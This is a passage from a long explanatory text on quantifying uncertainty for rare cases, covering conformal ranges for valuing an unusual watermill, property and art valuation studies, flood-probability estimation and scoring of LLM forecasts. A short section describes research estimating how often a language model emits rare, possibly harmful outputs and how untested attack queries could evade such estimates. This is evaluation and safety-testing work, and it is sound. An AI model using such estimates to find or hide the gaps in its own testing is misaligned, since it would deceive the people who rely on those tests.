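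Suppose the lender wants a 95 percent range for the mill and sets β to 0.1. The ten real sales alone would give an infinite range. With a large synthetic set, the method uses the larger of the synthetic threshold and the ninth-smallest real error, which is 19 percent. If the synthetic threshold is 27 percent, the range extends 27 percent on either side. But without trusting the synthetic data, the method guarantees only 9/11 coverage, or about 82 percent, the same as using the ninth-smallest error alone.

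Bashari and colleagues also prove that coverage is at least 1 − α − β − ε, where ε measures how far the synthetic errors are from the real ones. Even with perfect synthetic data, this guarantees only 85 percent coverage for the mill, though they often observed coverage close to the target. Both guarantees require the synthetic errors to have a continuous distribution and the real calibration cases to be exchangeable with the new one, so synthetic sales can't compensate for a mill that differs from the other ten.

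The method gave more useful sets with as few as 15 real cases in experiments that used generated photographs or older survey-style records in place of recent ones. Invented mill sales are a harder test because, if the same model values the mill and invents the sales, it may make the same mistakes in both, and its errors on the invented sales will then be too small.

### A warning from recession forecasts

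Calibrating a rare class separately can reduce coverage. In *Reaching the Tail*, Aadithiyan (2026) forecast an index that estimates the probability that the American economy is in recession. The model was trained on 635 months of data up to the end of 2019 and tested on the next 65 months. The forecast ranges targeted 90 percent coverage, using a method that adjusts its level as outcomes arrive.

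For forecasts six months ahead, ranges based on the most recent 254 training months covered 67.8 percent of outcomes. Calibrating recessions and expansions separately lowered coverage to 61.0 percent, even though every month was labeled correctly. Of the 65 test months, 63 were expansions, so their ranges no longer used the large errors from past recessions. Those errors were needed because the 90th percentile error was 27 points in the test period and only 3 points in the calibration data.

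Aadithiyan then chose the 254 months with the most extreme errors, both large and small. Coverage rose to 81.4 percent, but the ranges widened from 10.6 to 32.6 points. Across 200 random calibration sets, the spread of the errors explained up to 85 percent of the variation in coverage, while the number of recession months explained 2 percent.

This is thin evidence for choosing calibration cases by their errors. Only two of the test months were in recession. The coverage figures match 40, 36 and 48 hits out of 59 forecasts, so separate calibration lost four hits and the selection rule gained eight. That gain is unsurprising, because almost any rule that triples the width of a range will raise its coverage. Neighbouring months also tend to hit or miss together, so the 59 forecasts provide less evidence than 59 independent ones would. More importantly, a lender who picks calibration cases because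 their errors are extreme can no longer treat the new case as exchangeable with them, so the formal guarantee no longer applies.

The calibration errors were also too small because they came from months on which the model had trained. When Aadithiyan used errors from models not yet trained on that month, coverage with the ordinary window rose from 67.8 to 84.7 percent, a larger gain than the selection rule produced. Adding the rule then raised coverage to 96.6 percent, but with so few forecasts, neither 84.7 nor 96.6 percent is clearly different from 90 percent. The harm from separate calibration might also be different with these errors.

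### When nothing links the new case to the old ones

Suppose again that a new law strips mills of their water rights a month before the sale. No mills have been sold under the new law, so class-wise calibration has no past sales to use and gives an infinite range. The covariate-shift weights don't exist either, because there are no past sales of this kind to weight more heavily.

Fixed weights don't help either. A 90 percent range is finite only if the old sales hold at least 90 percent of the total weight. If the law changes prices so much that every dᵢ is 1, the bound then allows coverage to fall by at least 90 points, which leaves a guarantee of zero. Giving the old sales less than 90 percent of the weight reduces the possible loss but makes the range infinite.

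Information from outside the mill sales could restore a link between past cases and this one. If other kinds of building had lost valuable rights under earlier laws, the lender could treat those episodes as related tasks, though there would probably be too few to calibrate on. Or the owner could assume that the law lowers the value of every mill by 15 percent and leaves the scatter unchanged. The ten old errors would then apply to a valuation of 680,000 euros instead of 800,000, and the 90 percent range would run from about 469,000 to 891,000 euros. Its coverage would depend on the 15 percent being right, which the ten sales cannot test.

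## How well do these methods work for unusual houses and artworks?

Banks already value homes by computer, so researchers can test conformal ranges on tens of thousands of real sales. But most of these sales are of ordinary homes in busy markets, and there is less evidence for more unusual properties.

### How a computer prices a house

An automated valuation model is a program that estimates a property's sale price from records of earlier sales. Most are hedonic, meaning they relate a home's price to features such as its size, age and location. The simplest is a linear regression, which puts a price on each feature. Many newer models use decision trees instead (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with locally weighted conformal prediction*). A tree repeatedly splits the earlier sales, for example into flats above and below 60 square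 metres, until each group contains similar homes. It then values a new home at its group's average price. A random forest averages the estimates of many trees, while boosted trees are built one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

A decision tree has to put a converted mill in some group. If few mills have sold, that group will be mostly large old houses, and the valuation will be close to their average price. The records also tend to leave out the floor plan, interior quality and exterior design, which probably matter more for a mill than for a standard flat.

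The industry usually judges a model by how often its valuations come within 10 or 20 percent of the sale price. In Oslo, Hjort and colleagues' boosted trees came within 10 percent for 71 percent of flats and within 20 percent for 94 percent. The model that valued the ten mills would score 60 percent and 80 percent on the same two measures. These figures describe a model's whole record, so an owner can't use them to tell how uncertain one valuation is.

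### Ranges from past errors and ranges from assumptions

*Uncertainty in automated valuation models* (Krause, Martin and Fix, 2020) compares two of the most common ways to attach a range to a valuation. Error-based ranges come from the model's errors on earlier sales, as in conformal prediction, while model-based ranges come from the model's assumptions. The paper describes the field's terms and methods as highly unstandardised, so two providers may mean different things by "confidence".

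In a linear regression, the width of a model-based range is proportional to

s × √(1 + h)

Here s is the scatter of the model's errors, and h measures how far a home's recorded features are from the average. In a regression with eight features and 1,000 sales, the average h is 0.009. If the mill's h is ten times that, its range will be only about 4 percent wider than a typical home's. But if the errors scatter by 14.2 points on odd buildings and 5 points on houses, as assumed earlier, the mill's range should be nearly three times as wide. The formula misses this because it uses the same s for every building. An error-based range can reflect the difference, but only if the lender has data on the model's errors for mills or similar buildings.

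In *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*, Bastos and Paquette (2024) tested price ranges on home sales in the San Francisco Bay Area. They used quantile regression, which predicts percentiles of the price directly from a home's features. The unadjusted ranges contained far fewer sale prices than they should have. After a conformal adjustment based on past errors, they contained exactly the intended share. The adjusted ranges were wider for larger and older homes, which were harder to value. A mill would probably get a wide range for the same reason, but that range could still be too narrow.

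### Weighting by distance in Oslo

Hjort and colleagues tested whether errors on nearby sales give better ranges than errors from the whole city. They randomly split 26,362 sales of Oslo flats from 2016 and 2017 into equal sets for training, calibration and testing. They then compared ordinary 90 percent conformal ranges with three local versions. The first calibrated each city district separately, and the second used only sales within a kilometre. The third gave nearer sales more weight, so that a sale 800 metres away counted half as much as one next door, and a sale 1.6 kilometres away a sixteenth as much.

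Overall coverage was close to 90 percent for every version. With the best measure of error, the ranges typically spanned about 32 percent of the sale price, roughly half the width of the mill's 90 percent range. But this coverage is weak evidence, because a random split makes the calibration and test sales exchangeable by design. A real service has to value homes that will sell later, when the market may have moved. Hjort and colleagues note that researchers commonly split sales at random even though doing so avoids this problem. Schulz and Wersing (2020), in *Automated Valuation Services*, tested their models in Aberdeen on rolling windows of time, which is closer to real use.

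Ordinary ranges contained too few prices in western Oslo and too many in the east. Flats cost more in the west, and the model's errors in kroner were larger there. Dividing each error by the valuation reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. All three local versions made coverage much more even across districts.

Hjort and colleagues also simulated prices to see when local calibration helps. It didn't help when the scatter was the same everywhere. When the scatter changed sharply over short distances, the local versions gave narrower ranges, and the two based on distance gave the most even coverage across small areas.

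Distance is a poor measure of similarity for a mill, because its nearest neighbours are probably ordinary houses. Errors are smaller for ordinary houses, so a range based on those errors would be too narrow for the mill.

### Places with few sales

In *Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market*, three members of the same team, Hjort, Williams and Pensar (2024), studied places where few homes sell. Their data covered 84,975 sales in 286 Norwegian municipalities in 2015. Oslo had 18,028 sales, but 167 municipalities had fewer than 100, and the smallest had 10. The researchers warn that weighting by distance is less reliable when sales are sparse.

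They instead grouped municipalities whose errors had similar distributions, however far apart they were. Two distant university towns might share a group, for example. In theory, this grouping reduces coverage by at most the largest difference between any two municipalities in a group, measured by the share of errors below any given size. With the right number of groups, coverage in the average municipality was closer to 90 percent than with one national threshold or a separate threshold for each municipality. The improvement was greatest where the fewest homes had sold.

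Coverage still varied most in the smallest municipalities, partly because so few sales were available to test it. A municipality with 40 sales has about ten in the test set. Even if true coverage there were 90 percent, observed coverage would differ from it by 7 points on average.

The researchers also used the ordinary 90th percentile of the calibration errors, without the usual correction for small samples. For the ten mills, standard software would calculate that percentile as 20.2 percent, while the corrected value is 31 percent. A range based on the uncorrected value would have about an 83 percent chance of containing the price, not 90 percent. The missing correction may explain part of the shortfall when small municipalities had their own thresholds.

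A lender could group building types in the same way, but ten errors give little evidence of which group mills belong to. Even if mills had the same error distribution as a large group, one in twenty samples of ten mill errors would differ from that group by at least 41 points on this measure.

A small market can also consist entirely of ordinary homes. None of these housing studies reports coverage by how atypical a home is, which is what the mill's owner needs. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, show that conformal ranges can work with a small dataset. They valued each of 414 homes in and around Taipei using the other 413. Their 90 and 95 percent ranges had coverage within one percentage point of the target, although most of their methods estimated the price to within 20 percent for only about 70 percent of homes. A version that adapted to each home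 gave wider ranges to more expensive ones. But coverage over all 414 homes can be good even if the ranges miss the prices of the few strangest.

*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* shows how that can happen.

This 2023 paper gave price ranges only for houses that a model predicted would be expensive. Ordinary 90 percent ranges missed far more than 10 percent of those prices, while methods that accounted for the selection met the 90 percent target. A lender who wants ranges only for odd buildings makes a similar selection.

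### Artworks sold for the first time

Artworks are more like the mill than flats are, because each work is unique and may not come up for sale again for decades. In *Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation*, Mei, Moses and colleagues (2025) used 53,351 auction sales of at least $10,000 each, mostly at Christie's and Sotheby's. They trained models on sales from 1970 to 2021 and tested them on sales from 2022 to 2024, which is more realistic than splitting the sales at random. The models included linear regressions, boosted trees and neural networks that also received a photograph of the work.

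The table gives the share of the variation in log prices that each method explained, where 1 is perfect. For the networks with images, it shows the version that did best on first-time sales.

| Method | Works sold before | First-time sales |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, with any earlier price | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Network with image, with any earlier price | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Boosted trees, without earlier prices | 0.74 | 0.63 |
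| Network with image, without earlier prices | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Auction house's estimates alone | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Zou and Liu's elicited priors helped with New York homes only when there were few sales to learn from. Mei and colleagues similarly conclude that images add most when a work sells for the first time and has no earlier price. The first two rows of the table support their conclusion, but when no model received earlier prices, the network with images beat the boosted trees by 0.04 in both columns.

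The advantage for first-time sales is also uncertain. Without earlier prices, the network's score on these sales ranged from 0.57 to 0.67, depending on how much image detail it kept. Picking the best version after the test therefore makes images look more useful than they are. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the test period contained few first-time sales. Their data also come from works auctioned more than once, which may not be typical of works new to the market.

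Mei and colleagues report an average error of about 5 percent for the best models, but this seems to be a percentage of the logarithm of the price, which would make the errors in dollars larger than they first appear. At the median price of about $106,000, the best models would be off by a factor of about 1.8 on average, so a work valued at $100,000 might sell for $56,000 or $180,000. The auction houses' estimates would be off by a factor of about 1.4.

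All these results concern accuracy. The study did not test whether ranges contained prices as often as they should, although the low and high figures in each auction estimate would allow such a test. When Mei and colleagues write that combining the estimates with a model improves "calibration", they mean that it reduces the average error at different price levels.

They measured those errors after sorting works by sale price, which can make even an unbiased model look biased. Suppose works valued at $100,000 are equally likely to sell for $60,000 or $140,000. The valuations are right on average, but sorting by sale price makes the model seem to overvalue cheap works and undervalue expensive ones. Sorting by the model's valuation would avoid this.

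### Failed sales and influential valuations

A calibration set contains errors only for items that sold. If bidding at an auction does not reach the lowest price the seller will accept, the work goes unsold and has no sale price to compare with a prediction. Mei and colleagues trained models to distinguish 4,180 unsold works from an equal number of sold ones. The models were right 67 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The auction house's high estimate was among the most useful clues.

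Suppose that two more converted mills came up for sale, but the best offers were 40 percent below the model's valuations and the owners refused them. Judging by the ten recorded sales alone, the model values mills 3.9 percent too low on average. If the lender also counts the two refused offers as prices, the model appears to value mills 3.4 percent too high on average, and the 90 percent conformal range widens from 31 to 40 percent either side of the valuation.

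The right range depends on the question. Francke's *One size fits all* quotes a standard definition of market value as the amount a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on after proper marketing. Completed sales are a reasonable guide to that amount. But a lender who has to sell a mill after a default may not be able to refuse a low offer, so the failed sales matter too.

A valuation can also change the price that people later use to check it. Auction houses publish their estimates before a sale, and bidders and sellers may use them as a starting point. Mei and colleagues think this probably helps explain why prices stay so close to the estimates. Auction specialists also know more than the models about a work's condition and history, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

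Suppose a mill would sell for 700,000 euros if nobody saw a valuation, but the owner publishes the model's figure of 800,000. If this moves the price 40 percent of the way towards the valuation, the mill sells for 740,000 euros, and the recorded error is 7.5 percent of the valuation instead of 12.5 percent. If publication affected all ten mill sales to the same degree, the largest error of 31 percent would have been about 52 percent without it. Ranges based on the recorded errors could still suit future sales with published valuations, but they would be too narrow for other sales.

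These two biases can reinforce each other. If a valuation is too high, the owner may refuse reasonable offers, and without a sale the model's mistake goes unrecorded. None of the housing studies above measures either effect. A lender could start by recording failed sales and refused offers, and by keeping some valuations secret until after the sale.

### What European rules ask for

European banking guidelines set criteria for the statistical models that lenders use to value property. The *EAA Glossary*, published by an industry body called the European AVM Alliance, lists uncertainty, accuracy, how well the data represent the property, and regular quality checks among these criteria. Its summary does not mention a required coverage rate or a calibration test. The Alliance concludes that only models based on comparables can meet the criteria, but such models are hard to use for a building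 with few comparables.

*Assessing the accuracy of individual property values estimated by automated valuation models* (2023) explains that European law and valuation standards let human valuers use such a model as one tool among others, provided they can satisfy themselves and the client that its report is relevant. For the watermill, a valuer would need to know how many of the sales behind the range were of mills, and whether any mills had failed to sell.

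## How can a probability be put on an event that has rarely or never happened?

An insurer covering a converted watermill needs to estimate the chance that the river will flood it next year. If the mill has stayed dry for the 20 years since its conversion, the observed flood rate is zero. That doesn't prove the mill can't flood, so the insurer still has reason to charge for flood cover. The 20 dry years make a high chance of flooding unlikely, but they give little basis for choosing between a chance of 3 percent a year and one of 0.03 percent.

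### No floods in 20 years

The oldest answer is Laplace's rule, the formula that gave the right answers in the coin experiment. It adds one imaginary flood year and one dry year to the record, so the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5 percent. It assumes every chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely beforehand. The Jeffreys prior adds half a year of each instead, which gives 0.5/21, or 2.4 percent. It puts more probability near 0 and 100 percent than Laplace's rule does, and Harold Jeffreys designed it so that the answer doesn't depend on whether one works with probabilities, odds or some other scale.

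Both are cases of one formula. Write k for the number of floods in n years, and a and b for the imaginary flood and dry years that the prior contributes:

estimate = (k + a) / (n + a + b)

A different calculation gives an upper limit on the yearly chance without using a prior. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of 20 dry years in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is 13.9 percent. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of years, gives 15 percent. A yearly chance above 13.9 percent would produce 20 dry years in a row less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that the chance is 95 percent likely to be below 13.9 percent, because that claim needs a prior. The chance is 95 percent likely to be below 13.3 percent with Laplace's prior, and below 9.0 percent with Jeffreys'.

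All these calculations assume that the years are independent and have the same chance of a flood. If the river authority removed a dam upstream last spring, the 20 dry years may be nearly irrelevant.

The table gives percentage estimates for four priors. The last two represent an insurer who thinks floods happen about once in 100 or once in 1,000 years, and who gives that belief the weight of 100 or 1,000 years of records.

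| Prior (a, b) | No data | No floods in 20 years | No floods in 200 years | 10 floods in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (1, 1) | 50 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 5.4 |
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 50 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 5.2 |
| Once in 100 years (1, 99) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Once in 1,000 years (1, 999) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

After 20 dry years, the highest estimate is 46 times the lowest. Laplace's estimate is still about twice Jeffreys's after 200 dry years, because the numerator comes entirely from the prior as long as k, the number of floods, is zero. Ten floods would bring the two estimates close together.

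Neither prior suits a flood, because both start from an average chance of 50 percent a year. The insurer would do better to use shrinkage, taking the prior from the flood records of similar riverside buildings.

### Kinds of event that nobody has recorded

The insurer may also worry about damage of a kind that doesn't appear in the files at all. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimate for this while breaking codes in the Second World War. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

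(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If an insurer has 200 claims on old buildings, and 14 causes of damage appear only once each, the chance that the next claim has a cause not yet in the files is about 14/200, or 7 percent. This estimate comes from comparing each claim with the other 199 to see whether its cause appears among them. Only the 14 claims with one-time causes have no match, so 7 percent of the claims would have had a new cause if they had come last.

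The 7 percent is the combined probability of all unrecorded causes, and the method can't divide it among them. The method also requires that some kinds appear only once in the record. The mill's record contains only one kind of year, dry, which appears 20 times, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a different kind of year is zero.

### Splitting the event into steps

The insurer may have better records for some parts of a flood than for the whole. Suppose the river overtops its banks in one year out of 10, the sluice gate jams in one out of 20 such floods, and the water then reaches the ground floor one time in 5. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent, a year.

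Each of the three figures could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 3 to the power √3, or about 6.7. The chance would then be between about 0.015 and 0.67 percent. If all three errors have the same cause, such as an engineer who is too optimistic about everything, the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the range is 0.004 to 2.7 percent. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors gives a factor of about 15.

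The insurer should also use a higher figure than 0.1 percent. The probability of a single event is the average of the chances it might have, and if the estimate may be wrong by a factor of 6.7 in either direction, the true chance could be much further above 0.1 percent than below it. If each factor of 3 marks a 90 percent range and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 0.2 percent when the errors are independent and about 0.7 percent when they are shared.

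Splitting an event into steps fails badly if the steps affect each other and the insurer overlooks this. A sluice that jams one time in 20 on ordinary days may jam half the time in a flood, when the river carries branches, which would raise the estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The method also fails if the water can take a route nobody thought of, because the multiplied probabilities cover only the listed route.

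The steps can also be rising levels of one quantity. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use this idea to estimate how often a language model will produce a particular output, such as a harmful one, on random inputs. They tested it on the chance that a given token, a word or piece of a word, will be the model's top choice. The chances ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, so ordinary sampling would rarely find a single example. Their method works on activations, the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token:

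1. Collect activations from ordinary inputs and fit a probability distribution to them, with heavier tails than a bell curve.
2. Draw many activations and score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest competitor.
3. Set a level that some of the scores exceed. Record the share above it and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors and change them in small random steps, rejecting any change that takes them below the level. The fitted distribution guides the steps, so that the activations stay plausible.
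5. Set a higher level and repeat, until the target token is ahead. Multiply the recorded shares.

If a tenth of the activations pass each of seven levels, the estimate is one in 10 million, though no step involved an event rarer than one in ten.

Parulekar and Liu tested this on three small networks with one, two and four layers. They compared the estimates with reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text. Methods that search for actual inputs that produce the rare token often found none and returned zero. The strongest earlier method, which recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The new estimates were less biased but more scattered. A few were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the fitted distribution having the wrong tails. An insurer could apply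 the same idea to a computer model of the river, but the model's errors would affect the estimates at every level.

### Extrapolating from smaller floods

Extreme value theory starts from events that were large but not large enough. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance of exceeding a still higher level y is then

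P(above y) = P(above u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale of the excesses, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−(y − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit.

Suppose that the river rose above 2 metres in 10 of the 20 years, that σ is 0.4 metres and that the mill's ground floor is at 4 metres. The next table shows how much the probability of the river reaching that floor depends on ξ.

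| ξ | Yearly chance of reaching the floor, percent |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 |

With ten excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.3, so the data are consistent with every row of this table and with values well outside it. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 1,000 excesses. The formula estimates the probability of a flood that has never happened from the shape of a curve, and ten smaller floods are too few to determine that shape precisely. Still, the formula uses the water levels, which the count of zero floods ignores.

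The extrapolation fails when the worst events have a different cause from the moderate ones. For example, ten rainy winters provide no information about a dam burst. Aadithiyan's recession forecasts had a related problem, because errors from calmer months did not predict how large the later errors would be.

Parulekar and Liu describe how Jones and colleagues applied the theory to language models in a similar way in 2025. Jones's team estimated how likely each query in a small test set was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated to the riskiest queries that a much larger number of users would send. The same difficulty would arise if some users attacked the model in ways the test queries did not include.

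### How scores hide errors in small probabilities

An insurer who relied on a forecast of 1 percent when the true yearly chance was 0.1 percent would charge ten times what it should. But this error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. Forecasting 60 percent for an event with a 70 percent chance worsens it by 0.01, as much as about 120 such errors. On a benchmark that mixes rare and ordinary events, the average score will mostly reflect the forecasts for ordinary events.

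The log score penalises the error more, by 0.0067 on average, but it treats errors in the two directions differently. It penalises a forecast of 0.01 percent, which is ten times too low, by only 0.0014.

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of scores for very small probabilities, which they call the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, its basic version is

loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

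The integral adds up the distance from the truth at each point from q to p, giving more weight to distances at small probabilities. The factor in front of the integral makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the event is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. The user chooses α. When α is 1.5, the loss penalises an estimate ten times too high about as much as one ten times too low, and larger values penalise low estimates more. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

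The table shows the expected penalty for three forecasts when the true chance is 0.1 percent, with ε set to a thousandth of that chance. The scores have different units, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Forecast | Brier | Log | New loss, α = 1.5 | New loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.000081 | 0.0067 | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 | 2.93 | 6.62 |
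| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite | 59 | 993 |

The Brier score ranks a forecast of zero far above a forecast of 1 percent, though an insurer would probably consider zero the more dangerous error. The choice of α also changed which estimator did best in Parulekar and Liu's tests. With α at 1.5, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with the strongest earlier method on the two-layer one. With α at 2, which penalizes low estimates heavily, the earlier method did best because it tends to overestimate. Someone looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

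This loss works only when q is known. Earlier researchers had estimated q for the small networks from billions of runs, but nobody can rerun next year's weather to estimate the chance of a flood. With outcomes alone, rejecting a 1 percent forecast at the usual 5 percent level would take about 300 cases without a flood.

Forecasts can pass an overall calibration check and still be miscalibrated in the tail. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) illustrates this with 1,000 forecasts, 150 of which had outcomes above an important threshold. All 1,000 outcomes together are spread evenly across the percentiles of their forecasts, as they should be, but the 150 above the threshold are spread unevenly within the predicted tails.

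Their remedy makes two corrections. The first uses all the cases to compare the stated chance of crossing the threshold with how often outcomes crossed it. The second is based on how far outcomes went beyond the threshold, using only those that crossed it, and the user can blend it with the original forecast. On eight public datasets, the method improved calibration above the threshold but somewhat worsened overall calibration and proper scores. When the event is rare, the second correction has few cases to draw on. Only one of the ten mills sold for more than 10 percent below its valuation, so a lender worried about such losses would have to base the second correction on a single sale.

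### More capable models and the upper tail

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that the way a forecast is scored can reverse the ranking of language models. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked their capability by an index that combines standard benchmarks. Each model gave five percentiles for a future quantity, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers turned these into a full distribution, F, and scored it against the outcome, y, with the continuous ranked probability score:

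CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared difference is the Brier score for predicting whether the quantity will exceed z, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds.

Suppose two models both give a 10 percent chance that the mill's repair bill will exceed 50,000 euros. The first puts all of that 10 percent on a bill of 100,000 euros, and the second puts it all on a bill of 10 million. If the bill comes to 20,000 euros, both models get a Brier score of 0.01 on whether it would exceed 50,000. But the range above 50,000 euros adds 0.01 × 50,000, or 500, to the first model's CRPS and 99,500 to the second's.

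Merrill and colleagues first used a strategy game that was played by AI systems and generated worlds no model could have seen in training. They then ran tests on simulated and historical series. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's capability and its forecast accuracy, measured by CRPS. A positive figure means that more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
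| Strategy game, shortest forecasts | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest forecasts | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices, 19 American cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |

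More capable models made worse forecasts when growth sped up and later broke off, because they recognised the acceleration and extended it further. In straight-line series they kept their advantage even when a sudden drop followed. The Covid, housing and hyperinflation series were chosen because the break had already happened, so they can't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season in American states from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 series. On modern influenza data, which grow less explosively, the correlation was +0.14 and not significant.

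Scoring at one threshold gave the opposite result. On yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. To check whether the type of question caused the difference, Merrill and colleagues calculated both scores from the same percentile forecasts for the four game quantities that often declined, such as territory and treasury. The correlation was +0.50 with a Brier score at the median outcome and −0.51 with the CRPS.

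The study's appendix complicates the conclusion that capable models are worse at tails. For measles 16 weeks ahead, outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles only 21 percent of the time on average, rather than the 90 percent expected from calibrated forecasts, so most forecasts were too low. More capable models came closer to 90 percent and had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, which went up to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. Their poor CRPS must therefore come from how far some forecasts overshot. Several of the more capable models had average errors above 100,000 cases, against about 400 for three older models from Mistral, but a small number of extremely high forecasts can dominate such an average. When the researchers left out the three Mistral models, the correlation weakened to −0.20 and was no longer significant.

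The right ranking therefore depends on what the forecast is for. An insurer whose payout has a cap mainly needs to know whether losses will pass certain levels, and the more capable models were better at that. An insurer with unlimited liability would set aside money in proportion to the upper tail and could be badly misled by a forecast a thousand times too high.

Merrill and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of two sizes of Llama 3.1, each with and without instruction tuning. When the models forecast simulated epidemics 210 days ahead, tuning made the error at least ten times larger in 41 percent of series for the smaller model and 63 percent for the larger one. Tuning never increased the error that much on straight-line series.

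Knowing the subject helped only sometimes. When the researchers named the country and start date of the Covid series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the hyperinflations made no difference, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked about the episodes. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still extrapolated the trend, giving a median about seven million times too high. The models mostly ran with little or no reasoning in these historical tests, but letting three of the strongest reason at length barely changed their long-range measles forecasts.

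### A distribution over the event's probability

A probability of 4.5 percent based on 20 dry years rests on less evidence than the same figure based on 2,000 years of records. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built a calibrator meant to express this difference. A small language model takes a question and another model's forecast, and returns a distribution over the event's probability. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread is meant to show how uncertain that forecast is. The distribution is a mixture of beta distributions, and a beta distribution also describes the insurer's uncertainty after 20 dry years.

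A model that forecasts a distribution over an event's probability can't learn the distribution's spread from outcomes alone. A beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2 has a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points. With parameters 30 and 20, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only 7 points. Both give the event a 60 percent chance, so they receive the same log score whether or not it happens. Dai and colleagues confirmed this with 30,000 simulated questions. For one group, the true parameters were 50 and 10. Training on outcomes alone gave 1.4 and 0.4, which has roughly the right mean but a far wider spread. Adding simulated human forecasts gave 44.8 and 9.1.

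For real questions, the spread came from people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, it was the range of users' forecasts, and on the prediction market Polymarket, it was how much the price had moved over time. The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions and tested on 1,614 later ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the original forecaster, it improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and cut the average calibration error from 10.4 to 2.7 points. Its spread was also a better guide to forecast errors than the models' stated confidence.

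These gains are less impressive than they look, because 83 percent of the test events didn't happen. Someone who knew that rate and gave every event a 17 percent chance would have scored 0.141, better than Claude Sonnet 4 without the calibrator. The human crowd scored 0.061, though people could follow the news and the models had only their training data.

For a rare event, the spread can also be misleadingly small, because it measures how much people disagree or how much a price moves, and everyone may be relying on the same poor evidence. If every forecaster has seen only the mill's 20 dry years, they may all agree on 1 percent. Dai and colleagues also give no separate results for very unlikely events, so their tests don't show whether the calibrator can distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance.

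### Bots and professional forecasters

AI forecasters now nearly match professionals on the questions in Metaculus's tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot.

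Neither Wilson's headline results nor Metaculus' analysis of the spring tournament separates rare events from common ones, although the Metaculus analysis does group by type the 99 questions that both teams answered. The professionals did slightly better on 63 yes-or-no questions and the bots on 21 numeric ones, but there were too few questions to be sure of either difference. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Such questions have to resolve within a few months, so few of them can be about events that happen once in a thousand years.

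Even if the tournaments included some rare events, the scores would hardly reveal a large error in forecasting them. Metaculus bases its scores for yes-or-no questions on 100 times the log score. Suppose that five of the 99 spring questions concerned events with a true chance of 0.1 percent, that the professionals forecast 0.1 percent and the bots 1 percent, and that none of the events happened. The bots would score 0.9 points lower than the professionals on each of the five questions, or 0.05 points lower on average over all 99. This is small compared with the 95 percent range for the average difference in that tournament, which ran from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 in the bots'.

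## When should a system decline to give a verdict?

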